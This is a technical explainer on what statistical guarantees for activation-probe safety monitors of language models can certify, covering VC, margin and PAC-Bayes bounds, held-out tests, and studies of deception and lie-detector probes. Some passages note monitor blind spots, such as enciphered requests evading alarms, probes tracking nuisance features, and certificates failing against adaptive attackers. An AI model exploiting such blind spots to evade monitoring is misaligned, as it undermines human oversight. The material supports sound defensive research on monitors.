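# What statistical guarantees for activation probes promise under distribution shift and adversaries

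## What is an activation probe, and what does a guarantee say?

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to estimate whether some property is present, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack or whether the model is stating something false. Developers run probes alongside the model as monitors that raise an alarm when the probe's output is high enough. Statistical learning theory, which relates a classifier's errors on a sample to its errors on future cases, can put an upper limit on how often such a monitor will be wrong. This guarantee holds only under stated conditions, and in practice most of the difficulty is in whether those conditions hold.

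### Activations, scores and thresholds

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, called the activation and written h. The argument for reading activations with very simple tools depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, review the evidence and find much better support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have a direction, than for the strong version, that all do.

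A linear probe computes a score from the activation:

s = w·h + b

The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight in w, adds up the products and adds a constant b to get a score s. The monitor raises an alarm when s reaches a threshold τ. A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activation, so the designer also needs a rule for pooling them into one score. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried six rules, including the mean over tokens, the maximum and the last token alone, and got the best results from the three that take every token into account. The designer chooses the pooling rule together with the alarm unit, which is what a single alarm covers and may be a token, a prompt, a conversation or an agent's whole task.

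To train a probe, researchers collect labelled examples, run them through the model, store the activations, and fit w and b without changing the model. They usually use logistic regression, which converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts w and b to make that number high for examples with the property and low for the rest. A cruder method takes the average activation of each class and uses the difference as w. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who fitted linear classifiers to the activations of two image-recognition networks. Azaria and Mitchell applied it to language models in 2023 to predict whether a statement was true.

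Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model already produces. A probe adds one weighted sum per token, while a language-model monitor requires another model to read the whole conversation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. Retraining a probe also takes little compute. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives this as one reason probes are appealing for deployed safeguards, and cites Anthropic's combination of linear probes with separate classifiers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues report that their research at Google DeepMind informed the misuse monitors now running in Gemini.

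### Counting errors

Suppose a team tests a probe on 1,000 prompts. The counts below are invented.

| Probe score | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or above | 9 | 80 |
| 0.5 to below 0.8 | 81 | 20 |
| below 0.5 | 810 | 0 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

With the threshold at 0.8, the monitor flags 9 of 900 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 1%. It misses 20 of 100 harmful prompts, a miss rate of 20% (a detection rate of 80%). The false-positive rate and the miss rate together are the operating point. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 changes the operating point to a false-positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 0%.

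A classifier's risk is its expected loss under some distribution of cases. If every error has a loss of 1 and every correct answer has a loss of 0 (the 0-1 loss), risk is the probability of error. The observed risk is (9 + 20)/1,000, or 2.9%, at the higher threshold and 9% at the lower one.

AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The table gives 900 × 100 = 90,000 pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt, and we treat scores in the same row as ties. The 80 high-scoring harmful prompts contribute 80 × (891 + 4.5), and the other 20 contribute 20 × (810 + 40.5). The total is 88,650, so the AUROC is 88,650 / 90,000 = 0.985.

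Despite that seemingly near-perfect result, the same probe misses a fifth of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The gap can be wider in practice. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" interactions, where a model's output could have serious consequences. Mean AUROC on real-world data exceeded 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

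Risk can also be misleading because it depends on the mix of cases. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the monitor with its threshold at 0.8 would have a risk of about 1.02%, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a risk of 0.1%. A monitor can therefore have a low certified risk and still be useless. Certifying the false-positive rate on harmless cases and the miss rate on harmful cases separately, each with its own count of examples, avoids this problem.

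### The general form of a guarantee

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats such guarantees as confidence intervals for a classifier's error rate. Their common form is this. Let D be a distribution over inputs and their labels. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent examples from D,

risk under D ≤ observed risk on the n examples + ε(n, δ),

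where ε shrinks as n grows. For a probe that someone fixed before drawing the examples, one valid choice is ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). In the invented test n is 1,000. Taking δ = 0.05 gives ε = 0.039, so the team can claim with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 2.9% + 3.9% = 6.8%. A computed bound of this sort, together with its confidence level and its assumptions, is a certificate. Because n sits under a square root, cutting ε to a tenth takes a hundred times as many examples.

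The only random part of the statement is the draw of the n examples. D and the probe's risk under D are unknown but fixed. The observed risk varies from one draw to the next, and so does the bound. An unlucky draw contains too few of the cases the probe gets wrong, which makes the bound lower than the true risk. The probability of such a draw is at most δ. If a laboratory certified a hundred probes on separate samples at δ = 0.05, it should be prepared for about five false certificates, and it could not tell from the certificates which ones were false.

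ε is the margin of error added to the observed rate. δ is the probability that the bound fails, in which case the true risk may lie anywhere above it. In the example, raising the confidence (1 − δ) from 95% to 99.9% increases ε only from 3.9 to 5.9 percentage points. Bounds for rare classes are looser because they rest on fewer examples. A bound on the miss rate can use only the 100 harmful prompts, which gives an ε of 12 points at 95% confidence, so an observed miss rate of 20% guarantees only that the true rate is at most 32%.

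The sample and the cases the guarantee covers must come from the same distribution D. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, are unusually explicit about what this requires. They certify a safety monitor that is a language model rather than a probe, and that classifies prompts together with another model's responses. For the guarantee to hold, the other model's weights, decoding procedure and system prompt must stay the same between certification and deployment, and so must the distribution of prompts.

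Finally, the guarantee covers the average over D, not individual inputs. All 20 missed prompts in the table might be requests written in a simple cipher. The 6.8% certificate would still be correct, and a user who sent only enciphered requests would never set off the alarm.

### Bounds from training data, bounds from held-out data, calibrated thresholds

People use the word "guarantee" for three different objects, and they should not be swapped for one another.

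A bound from training data uses the same examples to fit the probe and to compute its observed risk. This makes the observed risk too optimistic, because training picked w for doing well on those examples. The inequality must therefore hold simultaneously for every probe that training might have returned, which makes ε larger. If training chose among a million candidates, all with equal weight before anyone saw the data, ln(1,000,000) is added to ln(1/δ) under the square root and ε rises from 3.9 to 9.2 points. A real probe has thousands of continuous weights, and a careless count of the possibilities pushes the bound above 1, making it vacuous, or no better than what one knows without data. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) acknowledges that such bounds often need an enormous amount of training data before they become small. Their advantage is that every labelled example can be used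 for training. Lamb and colleagues restricted training to adjustments that a few bytes can describe and obtained bounds between 17% and 23% on a dataset of about 300,000 examples, where a standard fine-tuning method gave only the vacuous bound of 1.

To get a bound from held-out data, the team fixes w, b and τ and then draws fresh examples. The 6.8% above is a bound of this kind. It includes no penalty for the number of candidates, because nobody used the test examples to choose among them. Langford describes this as a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier before a verifier reveals the test data. If the team looks at the results, adjusts the threshold and recomputes on the same examples, the bound no longer applies. The drawback of this method is that training on the held-out examples could have improved the probe.

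To calibrate the threshold τ, an operator chooses a tolerable error rate, such as 1% false positives, and uses labelled examples kept out of training (the calibration set) to find a τ that meets it. The guarantee covers only that error rate, so a probe with a calibrated false-positive rate can still have any miss rate.

All three need much the same conditions before anyone can apply them to a deployed monitor:

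- The examples are independent. Ten turns from one conversation, or a hundred prompts from one template, carry less information than their number suggests. (Threshold calibration can often make do with exchangeability, meaning that the examples have the same joint distribution in any order.)
- One distribution produces both the certification sample and the cases in deployment.
- The monitored model stays fixed. A probe's input is the activation and not the text, so further training of the model can change the probe's input, and its score, on an identical prompt.
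- The labels are correct.
- Nobody chooses inputs in response to the monitor. D may contain attacks, and Lamb and colleagues explicitly allow adversarial prompts in theirs. The condition fails when attackers learn which prompts raise alarms and change what they send, because the distribution then depends on the probe.

Langford says all his results depend on the assumption that examples are drawn independently from D, which he calls the only unverifiable assumption in his framework. His running example, daily rain forecasts, satisfies it only roughly, for days that are far apart. He does not need to assume the labels are correct, because D is a distribution over pairs of input and label, including wrong labels. When labels are wrong, the theorem still holds, but it certifies only agreement with whatever process produced them.

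### The label and the property

An operator cares about a property, such as deception or danger. The certificate concerns a label. Under any fixed D, a simple inequality connects them, since a probe that gets the property wrong has either disagreed with the label or agreed with a wrong label:

P(probe wrong about the property) ≤ P(probe disagrees with the label) + P(label wrong about the property)

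The certificate bounds the first term on the right. The second term, the rate of wrong labels, has to be estimated separately and added to that bound. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a certified error of at most 6.8% against the labels becomes an error of at most 11.8% against the property itself.

McKenzie and colleagues had to deal with the second term because they used GPT-4o to label both their training and evaluation data. They acknowledge that their probes may simply have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes". They checked some of the labels by hand and found substantial agreement, which lessens this concern. However, their probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency".

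Even with perfect labels, a score can separate the two classes on all the data and still depend on something other than the target property. Klein (2026) shows this with a two-line example in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be the target property and N an unrelated nuisance, each 0 or 1, and compare the scores s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. Under s₂, every case with T = 1 gets at least 1 and every case with T = 0 gets at most α. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, even though s₂ changes whenever N does.

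Klein then measured how much this matters in trained probes. In one experiment on restaurant reviews, service was the target and food was the nuisance, and opinions of the two agreed in 90% of the training data. Among probes on Qwen2.5-7B with statistically equivalent AUROC, editing only the opinion of the food shifted the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the systematic effect, though some sensitivity to food remained on the restaurant reviews. The obvious remedy is therefore to choose training data without the correlation, at least when the nuisance is known.

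In the extreme case, a nuisance agrees with the target on every example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which a model sees a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted to those trials could be tracking either one. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both classified held-out ally trials with perfect accuracy, but on rival trials their AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986. With no errors on 150 ally trials, each probe would receive the same certificate, an error rate of at most 2% at 95% confidence. Both certificates could be true, since they cover only ally trials. A larger sample of ally trials would shrink ε towards zero but would not show which label a probe tracks. That requires examples on which the candidate labels disagree.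 The game is artificial (the bit is in the prompt, and the answer is one token), but the argument about labels does not depend on that.

Published lie detectors seem to have milder versions of the same fault. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight linear probes from earlier work on data that separated truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one dataset, the prompt requests a sum with the answer in square brackets. The true answer then appears in the wrong brackets and a false one in the right brackets, so a probe that detects obedience to instructions picks the false one. Other datasets separate truth from how likely the model finds an answer, or from what a role-played character believes. All eight probes failed at least one test. Stress tests in *Position* (2026) found a similar weakness in deception probes, which often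 gave false positives on harmless sarcasm or recitation.

For deception, there may also be nobody who can supply correct labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be responding by reflex. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a role, and some prompts appear to change what the model takes to be true, in which case its false statement is arguably honest. They consider several workarounds, including labels based on the model's written reasoning, and judge them useful but probably insufficient on their own. If they are right, the second term in the inequality currently has no reliable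 estimate for strategic deception, and a larger test set with the same kind of labels would not provide one.

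## What can be certified from a probe's training data?

Suppose a team has n independent examples with labels it trusts, and uses all of them to fit a linear probe to activations with 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B. It wants to bound the probe's risk without collecting more data. Such a bound has to hold for every probe that training could have returned. The bounds below differ in whether they measure this set of probes by the number of dimensions, the margin, or the number of bits needed to write the probe down.

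### Dimension

A probe with continuous weights has infinitely many possible settings, so counting them gives no guarantee. But many settings raise the same alarms on a given set of n activations, so we can instead count the different labellings that linear probes can produce on those n points. Thomas Cover derived this number in 1965, and *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time.

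Let C(p, N) be the number of ways in which hyperplanes through the origin can split p points in N dimensions into two classes. The points must be in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. (This excludes duplicates, among other coincidences.) Now add one more point. For some of the existing splits, a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, and a tiny shift then puts the point in either class, so one split becomes two. Every other split remains one split. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of splits that double is C(p, N − 1). Therefore

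C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

and repeated substitution gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [sum over i from 0 to N − 1 of (p − 1 choose i)].

When p is at most N, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so C(p, N) = 2^p, the total number of possible labellings. The probe's constant b acts as the weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so N here is 4,097.

A linear probe can therefore fit any labelling of 1,000 activations in general position, even a random one. A team that reaches 100% training accuracy on 1,000 examples has learned nothing about its probe, since shuffled labels would have produced the same result. At 8,194 examples, a linear probe can still separate exactly half of all labellings, but at 10,000 the share falls below 10⁻⁷⁰. Perfect accuracy on 10,000 examples is therefore good evidence that the labels are related to the activations, but it does not by itself bound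 the error rate.

The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every labelling. For affine classifiers, which are linear classifiers with a constant term, it is D = d + 1, or 4,097 in this case. Once n exceeds D, the number of labellings is at most (en/D)^D, where e is 2.718, and this grows far more slowly than 2^n. The bound that Mohri, in *Support Vector Machines*, gives for hyperplanes has the logarithm of this count under a square root:

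risk ≤ observed risk + √(2D ln(en/D)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Because the labellings depend on the sample, the proof usually introduces an imaginary second sample of the same size and uses its error rate in place of the true risk. If a probe had a low error rate on the real sample and a high one on the imaginary sample, randomly swapping examples between the two would rarely reproduce so large a difference. This is true of each labelling separately, and there are only finitely many labellings of the two samples together, so one can add up their failure probabilities.

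With D = 4,097, the middle term is about 1.25 at n = 10,000, 0.59 at n = 100,000 and 0.23 at n = 1,000,000. It falls below 1 at around 22,000 examples and reaches 0.05 at about 33 million. Mohri calls the bound uninformative when the dimension is much larger than the sample, but for a probe of this size it is also uninformative at n = 10,000, where the sample is more than twice the dimension.

Only part of this is slack in the proof. *Margin Theory* (Abernethy and LeJeune, 2015) states that for a class of VC dimension D, there is a distribution on which a learner with (D − 1)/(16ε) examples has a probability of at most e^(−(D−1)/48) of reaching a risk of ε or less. With D = 4,097 and 10,000 examples, the learner is practically certain to have a risk above 2.6% on that distribution. The distribution contains many rare points, and the learner has to see more than half of them to do well. *A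 Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen) shows that affine classifiers with no training errors can still have a risk of order d ln(n/d)/n. If the unstated constant were 1, that would be 37% at n = 10,000 and 13% at n = 100,000.

These are worst cases, and real activations may be much more favorable. But they show that no proof using only the dimension can give a better bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the related point that such a bound can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly. A tighter bound requires some further fact about the data or the probe.

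### Margin

One such fact is how clearly the probe separates the classes. Let y be +1 for a harmful example and −1 for a harmless one, and again treat the constant and the threshold as the weight on an extra coordinate. The example's margin, y(w·h), is then positive when the probe is right, and larger when the score is further from the boundary. For a target margin ρ, the example's margin loss is 0 if y(w·h) is at least ρ, 1 if it is zero or negative, and 1 − y(w·h)/ρ in between. The average loss over the training set, called the empirical margin loss, is at most the share of examples with margins below ρ.

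If w has length at most W and every activation has length at most R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds for all such probes at once:

risk ≤ empirical margin loss + 2WR/(ρ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The bound does not depend on the dimension d because it relies on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well the probes can fit pure noise. Each training activation is given a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the average agreement between the signs and the scores of the probe that fits them best. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) proves general risk bounds in terms of this quantity. For linear probes, the best w points in the direction of the sum of the signed activations, so the agreement is W/n times the length of that sum. The sum is a random walk of n steps, each no longer than R. Because the signs are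 independent, the cross terms in the squared length cancel on average, and the average length is at most R√n in any dimension. The complexity is therefore at most WR/√n. The 1/ρ in the bound comes from the margin loss, whose slope is at most 1/ρ.

The two added terms depend on ρ, W and R only through the ratio ρ/(WR), the relative margin. At a relative margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they total about 0.76 at n = 1,000 and 0.24 at n = 10,000. At n = 100,000 they total 0.08, compared with 0.59 for the dimension bound.

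The activations determine whether a relative margin of 0.1 is realistic. For an activation of the maximum length R, the relative margin is the cosine of the angle between it and w. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 (0.016) with any given activation. A margin of 0.1 is about six times that, and most of the training set has to reach it. With a relative margin of only 1/64, the complexity term at n = 10,000 is 1.28, which is no better than the bound from dimension.

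The margin bound does not conflict with the lower bounds above, which depend on dimension. The lecture notes *Margin based generalization bounds* explain that on the difficult distributions the empirical margin loss is large even for a small ρ, so the margin bound is loose there too. Whether a probe has a good margin depends on the distribution, and nothing guarantees one. But the team doesn't need to assume anything about the margin, because it computes the margin loss from the training data, and a bad case produces a large bound.

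#### Large coordinates

R is the length of the whole activation, including parts that the probe ignores. Suppose every coordinate has a size of about 1, so that activations have length 64. If one coordinate is instead about 640 in every example, the length rises to about 643. A probe that gives this coordinate zero weight has the same scores and errors as before, but R has grown tenfold, and the added terms at n = 10,000 go from 0.24 to about 2. Bringing them back to 0.24 takes a hundred times as many examples. A large average activation shared by all prompts has the same effect, since it adds length without separating the classes.

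*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) bounds the Rademacher complexity by norms of the matrix of training activations. When W limits the Euclidean length of w, this bound replaces the maximum length R with the root-mean-square length over the training set. A few unusually long activations therefore no longer determine the bound, but a coordinate that is large in every example still counts in full.

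They also bound the complexity of probes whose absolute weights sum to at most W₁. This bound is W₁√(2 ln(2d)/n) times the root-mean-square size of the largest coordinate. The dimension d enters only through a logarithm, and for d = 4,096 the factor √(2 ln(2d)) is 4.2. If all coordinates have size 1, a probe that uses a single coordinate with weight 1 gets a bound of 4.2/√n, compared with 64/√n from the version based on length. For a probe that spreads its weight evenly, the length-based bound is smaller. One oversized coordinate loosens the W₁ bound even more than the length-based one, because the W₁ bound measures activations only by their largest coordinate.

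The practical remedy is to subtract the mean activation and shrink or drop the oversized coordinates before training. The team should compute these adjustments from other activations, which need no labels, so that the class of probes does not depend on the examples used to compute the bound.

#### Choosing ρ

A larger ρ makes the complexity term smaller and the empirical margin loss larger. For example, a probe might be trained on 10,000 examples, of which 3% fall short of a relative margin of 0.05, 8% fall short of 0.1 and 25% fall short of 0.2. If each of these examples counts as a full error, the bounds on the probe's error rate are 47%, 32% and 39%, respectively. The team would naturally like to report the lowest bound, 32%.

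The team can do so if it chose 0.1 before looking at the data. The formula holds with probability 1 − δ for one fixed ρ, so a team that tries many values and reports the best is more likely to report a bound that fails. *Margin based generalization bounds* gives a version that holds for every ρ at once. The proof applies the fixed-margin bound to a sequence of values, each half the previous one, divides δ among them, and rounds the chosen ρ down to the next value in the sequence. Rounding can halve ρ, so the complexity term doubles, and dividing δ adds a small term in ln log₂(2WR/ρ). At a relative margin of 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound's added terms together rise from 0.24 to about 0.46.

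The team can instead write down ten candidate margins in advance and use δ/10 for each. This leaves the complexity term unchanged and raises the total only from 0.241 to 0.252. The team doesn't need to search separately over the length limit W, because rescaling w and the threshold together changes no decision. It can scale the trained weights to length 1 and express everything in terms of ρ.

All these figures are for overall risk. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples are harmful, the terms added to the bound on the miss rate at a relative margin of 0.1 total 0.76, compared with 0.24 in the overall bound. A large training set can therefore certify almost nothing about the miss rate, which is the error that matters most.

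### Description length

The third measure of choice is the number of bits needed to specify the trained probe. Before seeing the data, the team fixes a code that gives every possible probe its own string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. If |h| is the length of the string for probe h, then the values of 2^(−|h|) over all probes add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). The team can therefore divide its failure probability among the probes, allowing δ × 2^(−|h|) for each. Applying the ordinary bound for a fixed probe to every h with its own share gives

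risk ≤ observed risk + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Each bit in a probe's codeword adds 0.69 to the numerator of its bound. The code may include billions of probes without loosening the bound for a probe with a short codeword.

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds generalise this. The team fixes a prior P, a distribution over classifiers, before seeing the data, and training may return another distribution Q, called the posterior. The complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from P. When Q puts all its weight on one classifier h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and a prior of 2^(−|h|) gives the |h| ln 2 term again. Lamb and colleagues use a single-classifier posterior so that their certificates apply to the single judge that is deployed. A general posterior would require drawing a judge at random for each case.

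Their prior gives a classifier a weight in proportion to 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute K in general. But any actual encoding is at least as long as the shortest one, so using its length can only make the bound larger, and the certificate stays valid. They also encode the length of the string, which takes a few more bits:

L = |h| + ⌊log₂|h|⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂|h|⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1,

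where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. Finally, they replace the square root with a sharper inequality. Let r̂ be the observed risk and r the true risk. With probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(r̂‖r) ≤ B, where B = [L ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)]/n

and kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The certificate is the largest r that satisfies the inequality. (Lamb and colleagues write it as a minimisation over a parameter λ, which gives the same number.) If there are no training errors, the left side is −ln(1 − r) and the certificate is simply 1 − e^(−B). It then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, which is much faster than 1/√n.

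#### Eighty bits against four thousand

Lamb and colleagues start from a guardrail model, a language model that someone has already trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and adapt it to a new dataset. The usual method is LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices that modify them. On their largest benchmark a LoRA adaptation takes between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. Their own method, LoRA-GT, trains as little as one number per layer. For a model with 32 layers and 2 bits per number, the weights take 64 bits. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 more, so LoRA-GT shares one scale across all layers, for a total of 80 bits. (The random seed and a flag for the compression method add a few more.)

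With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and no training errors, an 80-bit adaptation has L = 91, B = 0.0071 and a certificate of about 0.7%. A linear probe with one bit for each of its 4,097 weights has L = 4,116 and a certificate of about 25%. The gap persists at a training error of 5%, where the certificates are about 8% for the adaptation and 37% for the linear probe.

The table compares the three kinds of bound when the empirical loss is zero and δ = 0.05. For the margin bound, zero loss means every training example reaches a relative margin of 0.1. The dimension row uses the general formula given earlier.

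| Bound on risk | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension, D = 4,097 | vacuous | 59% | 23% |
| Relative margin 0.1 | 24% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| One bit per weight | 25% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 80 bits in total | 0.7% | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

One bit per weight is a severe restriction because each weight can then only be plus or minus one shared value. With ordinary 32-bit weights, the probe takes 131,104 bits, and the certificate is above 99.9% at n = 10,000 and still about 60% at n = 100,000.

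#### The certificates for judges

Lamb and colleagues tested five guardrail models: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They adapted each model to four benchmarks. Egida contains jailbreak attempts and the responses to them, OpenAI Moderation contains only prompts, and Aegis and BeaverTails contain prompts with responses. The ranges below cover all five models. All certificates hold at 95% confidence and are computed on the same examples used for training.

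| Benchmark | Examples | Certified error, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

The certified error for ordinary LoRA was 100% in every case. Certifying a language model's error below 100% from 792 examples, with none held out, is a notable result. On BeaverTails, the certified and measured errors differ by less than two percentage points.

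The last two columns show that the judge with a certificate makes more mistakes than the LoRA judge, which has none. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on Egida, test error is 16.8% with the certificate and 8.7% without. Lamb and colleagues chose LoRA's settings by lowest test error, which slightly favors LoRA but is not enough to explain the difference. A developer who cares about actual errors might reasonably deploy the LoRA judge and look for other evidence, such as a held-out test. On the two small benchmarks, held-out bounds became tighter than these certificates once about 10% of the data was set aside.

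"Non-vacuous" can also be a weak standard. Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier risk, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the label (0 or 1). Their Egida certificates for it range from 0.307 to 0.337, all above the Brier risk of exactly 0.25 that a judge would get without any data by always answering "50%".

#### What a probe would need

Lamb and colleagues certify no activation probes, and their small numbers do not carry over to a probe just because it is simpler. The 80 bits describe only the change to a judge that could already do the job. They leave out the original judge's billions of weights, which were fixed before anyone drew the sample. A probe's description can also leave out the frozen model's weights, but it must include all 4,097 of the probe's own weights, which usually start from zero.

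LoRA-XS, a method between LoRA and LoRA-GT, produced an adaptation of the smaller Llama Guard on BeaverTails that took 4,501 bits, close to the size of the one-bit-per-weight probe. With 300,567 examples, its certificate was 24.3%, against a test error of 18.3%. On Egida, with 792 examples, the best LoRA-XS certificate for any model was 96.1%. A probe of ordinary width with a few thousand labelled examples would probably be much closer to the Egida result.

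The theorem covers any classifier that can be rebuilt from an explicit code, so a probe with a short description would qualify. A team could get one in at least two ways. The first is to restrict the probe to a few coordinates. Naming 20 of 4,096 coordinates takes 179 bits, and adding 4 bits for each weight and 16 for the threshold brings the total to 275. With n = 10,000, the certificate is about 2% if there are no training errors and about 11% if the training error is 5%. The second way, which is closer to that of Lamb and colleagues, is to start with probes already trained on other data, one for each of 32 layers. If the team used the new examples only to choose a layer (5 bits) and a threshold (16 bits), a perfect fit would give a certificate of about 0.3%. Both methods help only if the restricted probe still classifies well, which has to be tested.

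Choosing among designs adds few bits by comparison. Recording which of K configurations the team selected takes log₂K bits, rounded up, so a search over 32 layers and six pooling rules (192 configurations) adds 8 bits.

Lamb and colleagues also require the original judge to be independent of the certification sample. It may have learned from the same kind of data, but not from those examples. They say they are not aware that their benchmarks were part of the judges' training data, which is weaker than knowing that they were not. The same requirement applies to a probe under all three kinds of bound, because the language model produces the activations. If the model saw the labelled prompts in training, its activations on them may not be typical of its activations on new prompts. An outsider cannot check this when the dataset is public and the developer does not publish the model's training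 data.

### Theory written for probes

The bounds so far come from general learning theory. A little theory deals with probes specifically, but none of it provides a certificate for a safety monitor.

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate how much data researchers need to compare two probing set-ups, such as two language models or two kinds of probe. The method runs both set-ups on a small pilot dataset, takes half the difference in performance as the tolerable error, and solves a generalization bound for n, the number of examples. The bound is a standard one for finite classes, with an error term of √(2 ln(2|F|/δ)/n) for accuracy, where |F| is the number of possible probes and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. For a logistic-regression probe on 4,096-dimensional vectors, with δ = 10⁻⁸, the paper reports an error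 of at most 0.039 at n = 65,536, and says that an error of 0.05 requires about 40,000 examples.

Those numbers look far better than anything above because |F|, the number of possible probes, was miscounted. Zhu and colleagues store each of the D + 1 weights (D is the number of dimensions) as a 32-bit number and take |F| to be 2³² × (D + 1). But each weight can take 2³² values independently of the others, so |F| is 2 to the power 32(D + 1). With this correction, the error term at n = 65,536 is about 1.67, which is vacuous, and an error of 0.05 requires about 73 million examples. Their recommendations may still be useful as a rule of thumb, since datasets of the recommended size always had a statistical power above 0.8 in their case studies, meaning a more than 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two set-ups. This experimental support doesn't depend on the bound being right.

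*Statistical Guarantees for Reasoning Probes on Looped Boolean Circuits* (Kratsios, Livieri and Neuman, 2026) gives a more recent and much more abstract result. It models reasoning as a tree of logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose output returns to the input for another round. The probe receives noisy evidence about N randomly sampled gates and must infer which operation each gate in the tree performs. It is a graph convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, so it is quite different from a probe that takes a weighted sum of one activation.

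Kratsios and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap between the probe's average loss on the sampled gates and its average loss over the whole graph is of order √(ln(2/δ)/N). The constant need not grow with the size of the circuit. Ordinary results for independent examples don't apply directly, because the gates belong to one connected computation. The proof maps the nodes onto a line with little distortion of the distances between them, and uses the fact that these networks give similar outputs at nearby nodes.

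The theorem concerns unseen gates in one fixed circuit. Its appeal for someone who reads a language model's activations is that a larger computation need not require more samples. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to inspect some locations in a computation and draw conclusions about the others. The theorem does not cover generalisation to new prompts, which a safety monitor needs, because each prompt sets off a new computation. Kratsios and colleagues say they chose a stylised model to isolate one statistical question. Their main statement also leaves the constant unspecified, so it shows how the error shrinks with N but does not give an error rate that an operator could use.

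## What does a held-out test certify?

Bounds from training data are loose because they must hold for every probe that training might have returned. A held-out test involves only one probe, which the team fixes before drawing the n test examples. The probe misclassifies each example independently with probability r, its true risk. The number of errors k therefore follows a binomial distribution that depends only on n and r, and the bound needs no complexity term. A probe with 4,097 weights and a judge with billions get the same bound if they make the same number of errors on n examples.

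The argument fails on the training examples because their average error is just the training error, not an estimate of r, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains.

### From an error count to a bound

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sample looks better than it should. For any x above 0,

P(observed risk ≤ r − x) ≤ e^(−2nx²).

Setting the right side to δ gives x = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), the margin of error used for the hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts. The inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the most variable case, an error rate of one half. A good monitor makes errors much less often, so its error count varies much less.

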